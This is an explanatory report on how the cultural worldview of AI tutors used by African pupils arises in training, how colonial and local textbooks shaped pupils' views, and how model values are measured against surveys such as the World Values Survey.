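# The worldview of AI tutors in African classrooms: how it is measured and whether it can be changed

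## AI tutors in African schools and how a worldview gets into them

An AI tutor is a chatbot or app that explains a subject, asks the learner questions or gives feedback on written work. It runs on a language model, a program that generates text. Pupils in many African countries now revise with such tools, but the models learned mostly from text written elsewhere. A twelve-year-old in Tamale, in northern Ghana, might ask a tutor for an example of a healthy breakfast. The tutor could suggest wholegrain cereal with cold milk, toast and orange juice, or millet porridge with groundnuts, fried bean cakes and an orange. A science teacher would accept either, since both contain starch, protein and fruit. But the cereal breakfast suits a home with a fridge, a toaster and a supermarket nearby, and a child without these may conclude that only other people eat healthy food.

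A tutor's worldview is the knowledge, examples, value judgements and ideas about teaching that are taken for granted in its answers. The term describes a pattern in those answers and need not imply that a program holds convictions. The pattern raises three questions: what worldview the models show in lessons, how a teacher, a ministry or a researcher can identify it, and whether an instruction to the model or further training on local material can change it.

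### How many pupils use them

Nobody has a reliable count of how many African pupils use AI. Van der Meer, Mare and Musoni (2025), in *AI in African education*, a paper for the European think tank ECDPM, found anecdotes of fast-growing use in secondary schools but little data. They could not establish whether AI use is more common in private schools than in public ones, or in towns than in villages. Their firmest number was that 42% of Kenyan internet users over 16 use ChatGPT, a 2025 figure from the data firms DataReportal and Meltwater. This figure leaves out everyone offline and most schoolchildren, and it does not separate homework from other uses.

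*Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that two-thirds of school learners surveyed by Oxford University Press in four countries, including South Africa, use AI chatbots to prepare for exams. This figure combines all four countries, so it can't be used as a rate for South Africa or for Africa as a whole. South Africa also had the widest device gap of the four, which suggests that any national average would hide a split between learners who have their own phone or laptop and those who borrow one.

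Still, the number of potential users is large. In the same month, a record 962,832 candidates began South Africa's school-leaving exam, the matric, and *From AI tutors to maths clubs, learners find new routes* (Pongweni, 2026) described digital tools and community programmes as extra sources of support for them. If one candidate in four opened a chatbot while revising, about 240,000 teenagers would have used one. *Learners in the Age of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), a trend report for the research group EdTech Hub, also treats generative AI as already affecting how students learn in low- and middle-income countries.

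Much of this happens outside any school's plans. A commentary in TechCentral, a South African technology site, describes teachers who try AI tools without direction from the education department because their learners already use them at home. Convenience is one reason. In April 2025 Meta put its AI assistant into WhatsApp and its other apps in Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, among other countries. Many of the people van der Meer and colleagues interviewed said that teaching tools work best on technology people already have where money and connectivity are limited. So a general-purpose assistant can become a child's tutor simply because it is on the family phone.

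Other tools are built for teaching. Rori, based in Ghana, teaches mathematics over WhatsApp, and researchers have run field trials of AI-supported programmes in Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. FoondaMate, a South African study helper, runs on Meta's Llama model. This arrangement is common: a local company decides how the tutor behaves on the surface, after a company on another continent has chosen the underlying model's training data.

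### How a language model is made, and what enters at each step

Engineers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text from web pages, books and other sources. They cut the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct tokens. In mathematical terms, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

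Suppose the words "for breakfast the children ate" occur 100 times in the training text, followed by "cereal" 90 times and "porridge" 10 times. The model minimises its average penalty by predicting cereal with a probability of exactly 90% and porridge with 10%. The proportions in the text produce this result even if nobody at the company believes that cereal is the normal breakfast. Since chat tools usually favour more probable wordings, a 90% share in the text can become close to 100% of the answers that the child in Tamale gets.

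The proportions of the training text are only one way a worldview gets into a model. Where people have published little about a place, the model may fill the gap with a plausible guess. If most of the text about a place comes from visitors, aid agencies or foreign newspapers, the model learns their perspective along with their facts. The shortage is worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text however many people speak them. Recordings of speech can be scarce too. *Mauritian AI tutor eyes SA classrooms* (Bannier, 2026) reported that Mauritius Telecom, which makes a tutoring platform called myt Learn, found too few recordings of Mauritian Creole to train its voice models, so its developers used AI to generate spoken examples from dictionary entries. This is a sensible solution, but a dictionary shows very little of how people use words to joke, scold or tell a story.

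A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and then on human preferences. In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to score answers from many thousands of these choices. If answer A scores higher than answer B by an amount d, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when d is 2. The developers then adjust the main model to produce high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

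When a model is trained on human ratings, its outlook comes from the raters and their guidelines. A girl might ask the tutor whether she must move in with an aunt who needs help at home. Raters may disagree about whether a good reply starts from her own wishes or from her family's needs, and training on a single score pushes the model towards the opening most of them prefer. Hiring raters in Nairobi might not change the result if they grade by a handbook from California. Some companies also have another model do part of the grading using a written list of principles, which gives the people who wrote the list much of the influence.

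Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. This has made the models far better at algebra, but it has little effect on the setting of a problem because the software checks only the final answer. A correct answer to a problem about baseball tickets gets the same reward as a correct answer to one about minibus fares.

Whoever builds the tutor adds the next layer by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the learner types anything. It might tell the model to address a Grade 9 learner, keep its answers short and offer a hint before a solution. If neither the prompt nor the learner gives any information about the learner's country or culture, the tutor's answer is called its default output. When a pupil types a homework question into a general assistant instead of a tutor, the model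 follows instructions that the company wrote for the general public.

Finally, the builder may supply curriculum documents such as a syllabus, textbook chapters or past papers. Software searches these for passages relevant to the question and gives the model both the passages and the question. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so it still falls back on its earlier training for anything the documents don't cover. The documents also reflect an outlook, since a ministry or a publisher chose what went into them.

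Funda Nam, whose name means "study with me", is an example of a narrow AI tutor. The training organisation ORT South Africa launched it for young people on its big data analytics programme, who can ask it questions in English, isiZulu or isiXhosa. Bannier (2026), in *ORT SA students get trilingual AI tutor*, reports that the tutor is trained specifically on the lessons from their classes. This could mean that the tutor is given the lessons as documents to consult, or that it was fine-tuned, which is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Either way, a tutor that keeps to one course has less occasion to draw on examples from another culture.

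Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and technology group, signed a memorandum of understanding with Mauritius Telecom in November 2026 and hopes to bring the school tutor myt Learn to South Africa before every subject and language has been adapted. Ziaad Suleman, who heads Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, told Bannier that "the key thing" to get right is the syllabus. Under this plan, maths, English and science could come first because much of their content is common across countries, while history may need more work. This is reasonable for the list of topics, since quadratic equations, for example, are the same in every country. But checking a tutor against the syllabus does not cover the story in a word problem or the tone of the feedback, which come largely from the earlier stages of training. English is also an odd subject to treat as common across countries, because its comprehension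 passages and essay topics are full of people who live in a particular place and have to decide what to do.

### Four things that "worldview" can mean

A parent or teacher who finds a tutor "too Western" may have any of four complaints, and fixing one may not fix the other three.

An AI tutor has cultural knowledge if its answers about a community's practices, sayings and history are correct. For example, a pupil in Kumasi might ask why her classmate is called Kofi. The Akan, the largest group of peoples in Ghana, give that name to boys born on a Friday. A tutor that answers "Saturday" has made a factual error, just as if it had given the wrong date for independence. The answer may still use a local setting, treat the custom with respect and explain it clearly.

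Examples and settings are the people, objects and places that an explanation uses. For example, a tutor helping a class in Kisumu, in western Kenya, to practise percentages might use a 60-dollar snow jacket with 25% off. The method is right, the steps are clear, and the answer contains no false statement about Kenya or judgement of anyone, but few in the class have needed to buy a snow jacket. One line in the system prompt could probably get the tutor to use a more familiar item. Sometimes an unfamiliar setting leads to an error, as when a lesson teaches four seasons to children who live with a rainy season and a dry one.

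Value judgements concern what is good, fair or sensible. A pupil in Lusaka writes a composition in which the eldest daughter finds a job and pays her brothers' school fees. The tutor corrects the grammar, gets local details right, such as pricing the fees in Zambian kwacha, and patiently guides the pupil through a second draft. Then it suggests a "stronger" ending, in which the daughter learns to put her own goals first. The tutor has presented a moral preference as writing advice. This is a Western default, an answer that presents a Western practice or value as if it held everywhere. Opinion on the two endings would be divided in both Zambia and the United States, so a claim that the tutor leans one way needs a comparison with what a stated group of people actually thinks.

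Teaching style includes whether the tutor explains or asks questions, whether it invites pupils to disagree, and how much it leaves them to work out alone. For example, a pupil in Kigali wants to balance a chemical equation. Her teacher works one example on the board and sets ten more, but the tutor only asks "What do you notice?" and keeps asking. The tutor's chemistry is correct, and only its way of teaching is foreign.

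Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia have all adopted competence-based curricula, which stress mastery and real-world application, as van der Meer and colleagues note. A tutor that keeps asking the learner to apply an idea may therefore be closer to official policy than a teacher's lesson in the same school, so teaching styles should not be sorted into Western and African ones. Style also has effects unrelated to culture. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) describes several studies in which students with general-purpose AI tools produced better work than their peers, then lost the advantage, or did worse, in exams without the tools. It contrasts these tools with ones designed or used for teaching. Mauritius Telecom developed a similar concern through experience. It started with primary schools but dropped them because the technology risked doing the thinking that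 young children need to practise themselves.

The four also call for different evidence. An examiner can mark an answer about Akan day names right or wrong, and anyone can count the dollars and snow jackets in a hundred lesson plans. A tutor's values can only be compared with the views of some population or with a standard that somebody has defended, because there is no answer key. Judging teaching style requires watching whole conversations and seeing what the pupils learn. A high score on a quiz about customs is therefore weak evidence about the advice a tutor will give to the girl with the aunt.

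### Which learners

"African learners" is a loose term for pupils in more than fifty countries, who speak well over a thousand languages at home and study in English, French, Arabic, Portuguese, Swahili and others. Muslims, Christians and followers of older religions often share a classroom. Exams and school budgets also differ. The porridge and bean cakes that suit Tamale would puzzle many children in Lesotho, while the bowl of cereal would be familiar to nearly everyone in a Johannesburg suburb. A tutor made in Africa can still be foreign to African pupils, as myt Learn, with its Creole voice and Mauritian lessons, would be in Soweto.

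The evidence covers this variety unevenly. Van der Meer and colleagues drew their cases from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, partly because they could work there in English and partly because they found very little to report from less developed digital markets. In low-income countries, most of them African, only about half of upper-secondary-age young people are in school.

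## What imported textbooks taught, and whether pupils absorbed it

African pupils learned from material made elsewhere long before chatbots, and for most of the twentieth century that material was the printed textbook. Researchers have had decades to study these books, and many have examined the worldview in them, but far fewer have tested whether a new textbook changes what pupils know or believe. A textbook's content is weak evidence of its effect, because pupils can read a very one-sided text and remember almost none of it.

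### What the books contained

*Representations of colonial ideologies in textbooks for history* (Kabombwe and Masinire, 2025) examines eight books, dating from 1938 to 1963, from schools in Northern Rhodesia, the British protectorate that is now Zambia. Six of them were for secondary schools. Secondary pupils read about the Tudor monarchs, Jethro Tull's seed drill, Richard Arkwright's water frame and the voyages of Vasco da Gama. The books described the pupils' own country as a possession that the British South Africa Company, and later the British government, had acquired. A 1963 book on modern Britain referred to "people sunk in superstition and barbarism", and in a 1960 history of Rhodesia the explorer David Livingstone finds tribes "almost constantly fighting each other".

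Most of this was factually accurate. The Tudors did reign in the years given, and Arkwright did patent his machine. The outlook came from the choice of what to include and from words like "savagery", so a test of factual accuracy would have missed it. The exam system also discouraged teachers from changing the content. They could choose their topics in the first two years of secondary school, but in the 1950s the leaving exam came from England, and a teacher who spent a term on local kingdoms risked the pupils' certificates.

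Colonial textbooks are hard to find, so Kabombwe and Masinire used the eight they could get and searched them for passages that fitted a Eurocentric view. This shows that such passages existed, but not how much of each book they filled. They also count use of the Gregorian calendar as Eurocentric, though nearly every history book now in print uses it. They report that two primary books from 1962, *This Is My Home* and *This Is My Country*, were exceptions that taught the history of the territory's own ethnic groups.

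An earlier episode from the same study is closer to the problem with language models. Around 1930, the Barotse National School taught its pupils the history of the Lozi, the people of that district, in a lesson called "Discussion". History then dropped out of the syllabus because there were no textbooks of local history, without any official having to decide that the Lozi past was worthless. Similarly, a shortage of digital text about a small community leaves a model with little to draw on.

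Science textbooks have an outlook too, and it is easier to measure, by counting where their examples are set. *Marginalisation of 'global South' epistemics* (Milaras and McKay, 2019) counted every example with a geographical location in *Essential Soil Science*, a 2002 textbook that some South African universities prescribed or recommended. Of the 187 examples, 86% concerned high-income countries, including 48% on the United Kingdom and 21% on the United States. Africa had 4%, or about eight examples, including irrigation in Egypt and Sudan and erosion in Ethiopia and Kenya. India and China had one each. The British material included the irrigation rate for potatoes, the national shortfall in liming, and pages of fertiliser guidelines from the UK's agriculture ministry.

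In this subject the setting affects the answer, whereas a snow jacket in a percentages problem is only unfamiliar. Farmers spread lime to make soil less acid, and the right amount depends on the soil, the rainfall and the crop. British application rates may be wrong for a South African field, so a student from Limpopo who learns them and later advises farmers at home could cause those farmers to lose money or a harvest. Milaras and McKay cite modelling research in which generalising across soils and climates led to significant errors in estimates of crop yield, drainage and fertiliser levels.

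They also argue that such a book alienates African students and lowers their marks. This is plausible, but they tested no students. They also acknowledge that a count of places is only one indicator of how well a book suits African readers.

Yves Lenoir and Valérie Jean (2012) studied textbooks in five French-speaking African countries. According to Milaras and McKay's brief summary of that work, some of the books had no local context and could have passed for books meant for pupils in France, while others added a few superficial local details. An editor could make such a change by renaming a character from Pierre to Amadou and leaving the story set in France. Developers could adapt an AI tutor just as superficially.

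### Local authors and local slants

By the 1980s many of the "British" school books in Africa had African authors. *African Studies in Schools* (1982), an article on the role of publishers, reports that Longman's Africa and Caribbean division alone published about 100 new books a year. Most of the British publishers' books for Africa were school books, written mainly by local specialists to suit local syllabuses. The article flatters the publishers and doesn't count authors, but later evidence supports its account.

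*Where Have All the Textbooks Gone?* (Read 2015), a World Bank study, surveyed 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. All of them had locally written and published textbooks for at least some grades, and eight had them at every level surveyed. Ownership also shifted in the 1990s, when Longman sold its Kenyan company, which became Longhorn, and Heinemann sold its Kenyan company to local managers. French-speaking countries changed more slowly, and state publishers and multinationals still dominated in many of them. Textbooks from London were therefore much more typical of African classrooms in 1950 than in 2015.

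Local authorship changes a book's slant but does not remove it. *A "Matter of the Whites"?* (Bentrovato and Rath, 2018) compared accounts of the First World War in 93 textbooks published since 1990, 60 from six European countries that once held African colonies and 33 from 15 African countries. About two million Africans took part in the war as soldiers or carriers, and more than 200,000 of them died. Most of the European books had little on this. They tended to explain the "world" in "world war" by the entry of the United States, and most left out the war's effects on Africa. French books were a partial exception, and one had a separate chapter on soldiers from the colonies and the prejudice they met.

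The African books had far more on African soldiers, famine and forced labour, but their writers disagreed about why Africans fought. In a Tanzanian secondary-school textbook published in Dar es Salaam, people in the colonies "joined" the war to "support" and "protect" their colonial masters. A team of African teachers, writing for the Paris publisher Hatier, called recruitment in some areas "a veritable manhunt". The book published in Paris was therefore more critical of recruitment than the one published in Dar es Salaam, the opposite of what the publishers' locations would suggest. The Tanzanian book is not consistent in its outlook either, since a few pages later its author describes how Europeans exploited Africans more intensively to recover their war losses.

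National pride shaped the choice of episodes. Congolese writers celebrated the Congolese soldiers' victory at Tabora, in what is now Tanzania. A Mozambican book concentrated on the Barue rebellion against the Portuguese. South African books concentrated on the battle of Delville Wood and the sinking of the troopship *Mendi*. Bentrovato and Rath found few attempts on either continent to present the colonies' part in the war from several perspectives.

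This complicates the idea of correcting a foreign tutor with local textbooks. Approved history books from Kinshasa would probably give a tutor better answers about Tabora, but also the version of events that Congolese schools prefer, which a pupil in Dar es Salaam might also find foreign.

### A new politics textbook in China

The strongest causal evidence that school material changes attitudes probably comes from China, where the government rewrote textbooks to change students' minds. That is very different from a British author using a British example out of habit.

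Textbooks' influence is hard to isolate because people who used different books also differ in other ways, such as when or where they grew up, and these differences could explain a difference in their views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gets around this problem by using the timing of a reform in China. Nearly every province introduced new senior high school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, but in different years. Within a province, students who entered high school one September studied the old politics course for three years, while those who entered the next September studied the new one. The college entrance exam changed with the books, so both groups had a strong reason to learn the material they were taught.

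In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Their basic model was

attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β × (1 for the new books, 0 for the old) + individual variation.

The cohort effect accounts for differences between years that affect all students, such as national news, and the province effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as income. β is the remaining effect, that of the new books. In an invented example, average trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 between two neighbouring cohorts in a province that switched books, and from 3.1 to 3.2 in a province that did not. The effect of the switch is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points.

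This comparison is valid only if attitudes in the two provinces would have changed in the same way without the new books. Adoption was not random, since richer provinces tended to adopt the books earlier. But attitudes were not moving in the intended direction before the change, and they jumped with the first cohort to use the new books. The results also held after allowing for a separate trend in each province.

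In 2001 China's education ministry wrote that schooling should "form in students a correct worldview". The new politics books added material on the rule of law, "socialist democracy" and the state's role in the economy. Students who had used them trusted officials more and thought bribery less common than students who had used the old books. They also rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These views shifted by around 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the old-book group to between its 54th and 58th percentiles.

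Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of students who adopted the intended view after using the new books, among those who would not otherwise have held it. If 40 students in 100 would trust the local government without the new book and 45 would with it, the persuasion rate is 5 out of the remaining 60, or about 8%. The median rate across all the survey's outcomes was 8%, and more than a quarter of outcomes had rates above 20%. For comparison, an earlier study estimated the persuasion rate of the American channel Fox News at roughly 3% to 8%.

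The textbooks failed to achieve other aims. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly instead of rising, although neither change was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the books put less emphasis on the environment and that students thought protecting it would compete with economic growth.

The new books changed students' reported opinions more clearly than their behaviour. Students who had used them were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets. But they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have worked with classmates from ethnic minorities. Undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to vote, so the political result may be a poor guide to what they would do later.

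The students were probably not just repeating exam answers. Cantoni and colleagues took most of their questions from existing social surveys and collected the answers privately online, and the replies were spread across the whole scale instead of bunching at one approved point. The new books also did not simply make students more trusting of everyone, since trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise along with trust in officials.

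The sample is a more serious worry. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded. The team later approached 446 students who had not taken part, and 347 filled in a paper version. The estimated effects had the same direction as in the original survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions, but the results were quite different for political behaviour and for views on whether ordinary people judge leaders well. Peking University students also don't represent Chinese teenagers in general. They had mastered the textbooks better than most, which might enlarge the effect, but they also have a reputation for liberal and critical views, which might shrink it.

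There is less evidence of this kind from Africa. Cantoni and colleagues mention an experiment, published by Friedman and others in 2011, in which access to more schooling affected Kenyan women's political and social views. The experiment could not separate the effect of lesson content from the other effects of staying in school.

The Chinese study therefore supports only the conclusion that teaching material can shift attitudes for years when a state deliberately rewrites the books and examines students on them. It does not estimate how three years of examples about cereal breakfasts and baseball tickets would affect a pupil in Ghana. Material that pupils meet in passing might have less effect, because nobody has to memorise it. It might also influence them more easily without their noticing, since it makes no argument that they could reject. The study did not test either possibility.

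### Official textbooks in rural Kenya

A textbook can change a pupil's outlook only if the pupil can read it. *Many Children Left Behind?* (Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin, 2007) reports a trial in 100 primary schools in Busia and Teso, two districts in western Kenya where most pupils were in classes with fewer than one English textbook for every 20 children. The researchers divided the schools into four groups of 25 by assigning every fourth school on an alphabetical list to the same group. In early 1996, one group received official government textbooks, with about six English books for every ten pupils and one mathematics book for every two. The other schools served as the comparison.

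The books had almost no effect on the average pupil, but stronger pupils benefited. After a year, average scores in the textbook schools were 0.02 standard deviations higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and the most precise of the team's methods ruled out a gain of 0.07 or more. When the researchers split pupils into fifths by their scores before the trial, the estimated effects from the weakest fifth to the strongest were −0.05, −0.02, 0.03, 0.14 and 0.22. Only the effects for the top two fifths were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect for the second-strongest fifth was only barely so. The books also helped pupils in the final year of primary school, most of whom were strong because weaker pupils had repeated a year or left. In the textbook schools, 43% of these final-year pupils went on to secondary school, compared with 38% in the comparison schools.

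A large part of the explanation is that the books were in English, the third language of most of these children after their mother tongue and Swahili. The team later visited 50 schools and asked the middle-ranked pupil in each grade to read the English textbook. Only 16% of these pupils could do so in grade 3 and 28% in grade 4. By grade 6 more than 90% could read the words, although many may still have struggled to learn from the book.

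The trial did not test imported content, because the textbooks were Kenyan and the Kenyan government had approved them. Glewwe and colleagues note that Kenyan history and geography had replaced English history and geography, and that the children in the pictures were Kenyan. The books would have scored very well on a count of local names and places, like the one for the soil science book. But the design of the course had survived from colonial times. The colonial schools had trained a small elite for government work, and the later curriculum still used a pace and a language that suited children of educated parents.

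The trial also shows that a simple comparison can mislead. In the schools without the new books, pupils whose families had bought an English textbook scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English, even after the researchers allowed for the parents' education and land. Families probably bought books for the children who were already doing well. Comparing pupils who use an AI tutor with pupils who don't has the same problem, so randomised trials matter for tutors too.

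Glewwe and colleagues measured test scores and progress through school, but not attitudes. Still, a child who cannot read a page about fractions is unlikely to absorb the social assumptions in its word problems. If that is right, mainly the strongest pupils absorbed the outlook of English-language textbooks, and these pupils were the most likely to become teachers, officials and textbook authors.

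### From a textbook to a tutor

A textbook normally has to pass an inspection. Read describes how publishers in many African countries submit competing titles to the education ministry, whose evaluators judge them on content, presentation, durability and, in some countries, price. The winners go on an approved list, typically for about five years, and schools in countries such as Kenya and Rwanda choose from it. Approval doesn't make a book neutral, as the Chinese reform shows, but it does mean that inspectors, teachers and parents can all read the same text and object to specific sentences in it.

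An AI tutor has no fixed page to inspect. It may answer the same question differently for two pupils, or for one pupil on two days, and its maker can replace the underlying model during the school term. An inspector can therefore only sample its answers. Suppose that 2% of them present a Western practice as universal. If the inspector reads 50 answers chosen at random, the chance of seeing none of these is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The inspector would need to read 149 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is manageable for one subject and one version of the tutor, but the work starts again with each new version. Many pupils also use a general assistant that no ministry has approved.

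Privacy also makes it harder to check later what pupils were taught. Kabombwe and Masinire could still read what Northern Rhodesian pupils had read more than sixty years earlier. But a pupil's conversation with an AI tutor may be visible only to the pupil and the company, and a researcher needs permission from both to study it. Parents are unlikely to notice a pattern spread over a few hundred short chats.

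A teacher can also limit what pupils learn from a textbook. In the Kenyan trial, observers saw textbooks in use in 62% of lessons in the schools that had received them, so even there teachers often taught without the book. They could also skip a chapter or contradict it. When a pupil revises with a chatbot at home, no teacher is there to leave material out or contradict it.

A pupil can, however, question a tutor, which is an advantage over a printed book. The child in Tamale can type that there is no fridge at home and ask for another breakfast, and the tutor will probably suggest one. But this depends on the pupil noticing that something is off, and a twelve-year-old may take the cereal for the correct answer. Even a suspicious pupil is not fully protected. Chinese students knew that the Communist Party shaped their politics course, and they could find other views online, yet their attitudes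 still changed. A pupil who thinks of a tutor as a neutral machine has less reason to be on guard than they had.

The amount and kind of exposure also differ. Chinese students spent three years on a course whose message the state had planned, with a university place at stake. A tutor's assumptions come up in passing, and no exam rewards a pupil for sharing them. But one tutor may help with mathematics, English and biology, and also advise a pupil whose aunt wants help at home. The Chinese effect sizes should therefore not be used to forecast the effect of tutors, which could be smaller or larger.

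The Kenyan result applies more directly to AI tutors, because pupils have to understand any text to learn from it. Unlike the Kenyan books, a tutor can explain a word, move to an easier level or switch languages, if it handles the pupil's language well enough. If it doesn't, pupils who already read and write English comfortably will again gain the most, and they will also absorb the most of whatever outlook comes with the answers.

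## Comparing models with surveys of African populations

Researchers measure a tutor's values by comparing the underlying model's answers with people's. For decades, survey organisations have asked representative samples of adults about God, family, authority and politics, and they publish the results by country. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and calculate how far its answers are from those of Nigerians, for example. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the surveys leave out many African countries, and a model's answers may change with the wording of the questions.

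### From a questionnaire to a distance

The human answers come from an opinion survey. Interviewers ask a sample of adults, often a thousand or more in each country, a fixed set of questions. Statisticians then weight the replies so that the sample matches the population in age, sex and other features. The result for each question is a set of percentages. In an invented example, 10% of people strongly disagree with the statement "A child should obey an elder even when the elder is wrong", 20% disagree, 30% agree and 40% strongly agree.

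The researcher then gives the model the same statement and options, and tells it to reply with only a number. To get the default output, the researcher names no country. For cultural prompting, the researcher adds a line telling the model that it is, for example, an average human being born and living in Ghana.

Some researchers ask the model each survey question once, with its temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. Others ask each question many times at a higher temperature and count the answers, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option. Such an estimate mainly tests cultural knowledge. A model may correctly estimate that most adults in a country value obedience and still advise a pupil to stand up to her aunt.

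Suppose that the model, asked many times about the obedient child, strongly disagrees in 40% of its answers, disagrees in 30%, agrees in 20% and strongly agrees in 10%. A common measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of moving that turns one set of answers into the other. Moving 30% of the model's answers from the first option to the fourth, three steps away, costs 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Moving another 10% from the second option to the third costs 0.1. The model's answers now match the people's, at a total cost of 1.0. Adding up the gaps between the running totals gives the same result:

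W = |0.10 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.70| + |0.60 − 0.90| = 1.0

The largest possible distance on a four-option question is 3, when every respondent chooses one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. Dividing by 3 gives 0.33, which researchers can compare with results from questions that have more or fewer options. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses this version because it takes the order of the options into account, so answering "agree" instead of "strongly agree" counts as a smaller error than answering "strongly disagree".

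Comparing averages would also reveal this gap, since the people average 3.0 on the four-point scale and the model 2.0, but it can miss others. Suppose half a country strongly disagrees with a statement and half strongly agrees, while the model's answers split evenly between "disagree" and "agree". Both averages are 2.5, even though the tutor would give pupils mild views that nobody in the country holds. The distance is again 1.0, or 0.33 after dividing by 3, because half of the model's answers must move one step down and half one step up to match the people.

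*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models gave similar answers for all the countries tested. These answers were near the centre of almost every scale and far from the survey values. A tutor that answers this way might offend few people but represent neither side of a divided classroom.

A distance also means little without a comparison. Some researchers subtract the normalised distance from 1 and report the result as an alignment score. The model in the first example would score 0.67, which looks fairly high even though the model reversed the country's opinion. A program that chose among the four options at random would score higher, at 0.83.

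### Five GPT models on a map of values

Most later work builds on a study by Tao, Viberg and colleagues, which exists in two versions. *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), published in *PNAS Nexus*, added GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o.

The researchers used ten questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey, and its European counterpart. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's aims for the next ten years, and the qualities that children should learn at home. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had chosen them to map the world's values.

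To get from ten answers to a point on a map, a statistical method called principal component analysis finds two weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The first sum sets the horizontal position. It runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The second sets the vertical position, from traditional views of religion, family and authority to secular ones. A country's point is the average of its respondents. Tao and colleagues ran each model's answers through the same sums and measured the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories:

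d = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure compares a model with a country's average, so it can miss divisions within the population. The two sums also account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

By default, GPT-4 was closest to Andorra and Finland (both 0.36), followed by Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Its average distance from all 107 places was 2.53. Three of the five countries farthest from it were African: Libya (4.15), Ghana (3.91) and Tunisia (3.91). The other two were Jordan (4.24) and Yemen. All the models leaned towards self-expression, but their position between traditional and secular values varied between versions.

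Cultural prompting cut the average distance from 2.53 to 1.52 for GPT-4 and from 2.84 to 1.58 for GPT-3.5, but only from 2.39 to 2.11 for the older GPT-3. For GPT-4 and later models, it improved alignment for 71% to 81% of countries.

In the 2023 results, the five countries farthest from GPT-4 after cultural prompting were Georgia, Ukraine, Romania, Taiwan and South Korea, with South Korea the closest of the five at 2.58. Ghana, Libya and Tunisia must therefore have ended at 2.58 or less, which means the distance fell by at least 1.33 for Ghana and Tunisia and at least 1.57 for Libya. They could still be about as far from the model as the average country was before cultural prompting. Jordan, which had started farthest away, ended at 1.52.

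For about 23 of the 107 places, the gap with GPT-4 did not narrow. Tao and colleagues name Taiwan and South Korea as places where it widened. Ghana, Libya and Tunisia are not among the 23 because their gaps narrowed, but this does not show whether the same happened for Kenya or Zimbabwe. To find out, a developer building a tutor in Nairobi would have to run the ten questions with and without the word "Kenya", which would take an afternoon.

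Two North African results are missing for other reasons. Tao and colleagues dropped Egypt because its survey data lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. They could not assign GPT-3.5 a position when prompting it to answer as a Libyan, because it refused to answer the question on homosexuality in all ten wordings they tried.

The map's "African-Islamic" region groups Ghana, a mostly Christian country, with Jordan and Yemen. The label is only used to colour the map and does not affect the distances. But a statement that a model is far from "African-Islamic values" should not be taken as a finding about Africa in general.

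### The same test on newer models

Later models also fall on the self-expression side of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese partnership. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were on that side. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent of them, was at 1.28 on the horizontal scale. That is much closer to the country average of 0.38 than GPT-4o, which was at 3.66, but one model doesn't establish a trend.

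The remaining two models refused too often. Llama 3.1 8B did not answer questions on homosexuality or abortion, however they were worded, and AceGPT, which was trained further on Arabic text, did not answer on national pride. Developers train models to be careful with sensitive subjects, and questions on these subjects often separate countries most clearly. A refusal may also be a sensible reply to a pupil, so it shouldn't count as a foreign value.

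FoondaMate, the South African study helper, runs on a Llama model, so results for Llama models are more relevant to African pupils than most. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger Llama models and three others that anyone can download. The average distance for Llama 3.3 was 2.22 by default and 0.97 when they added a line calling the model a citizen of the country being tested. The same line reduced the distance for Llama 4 only from 2.82 to 2.01.

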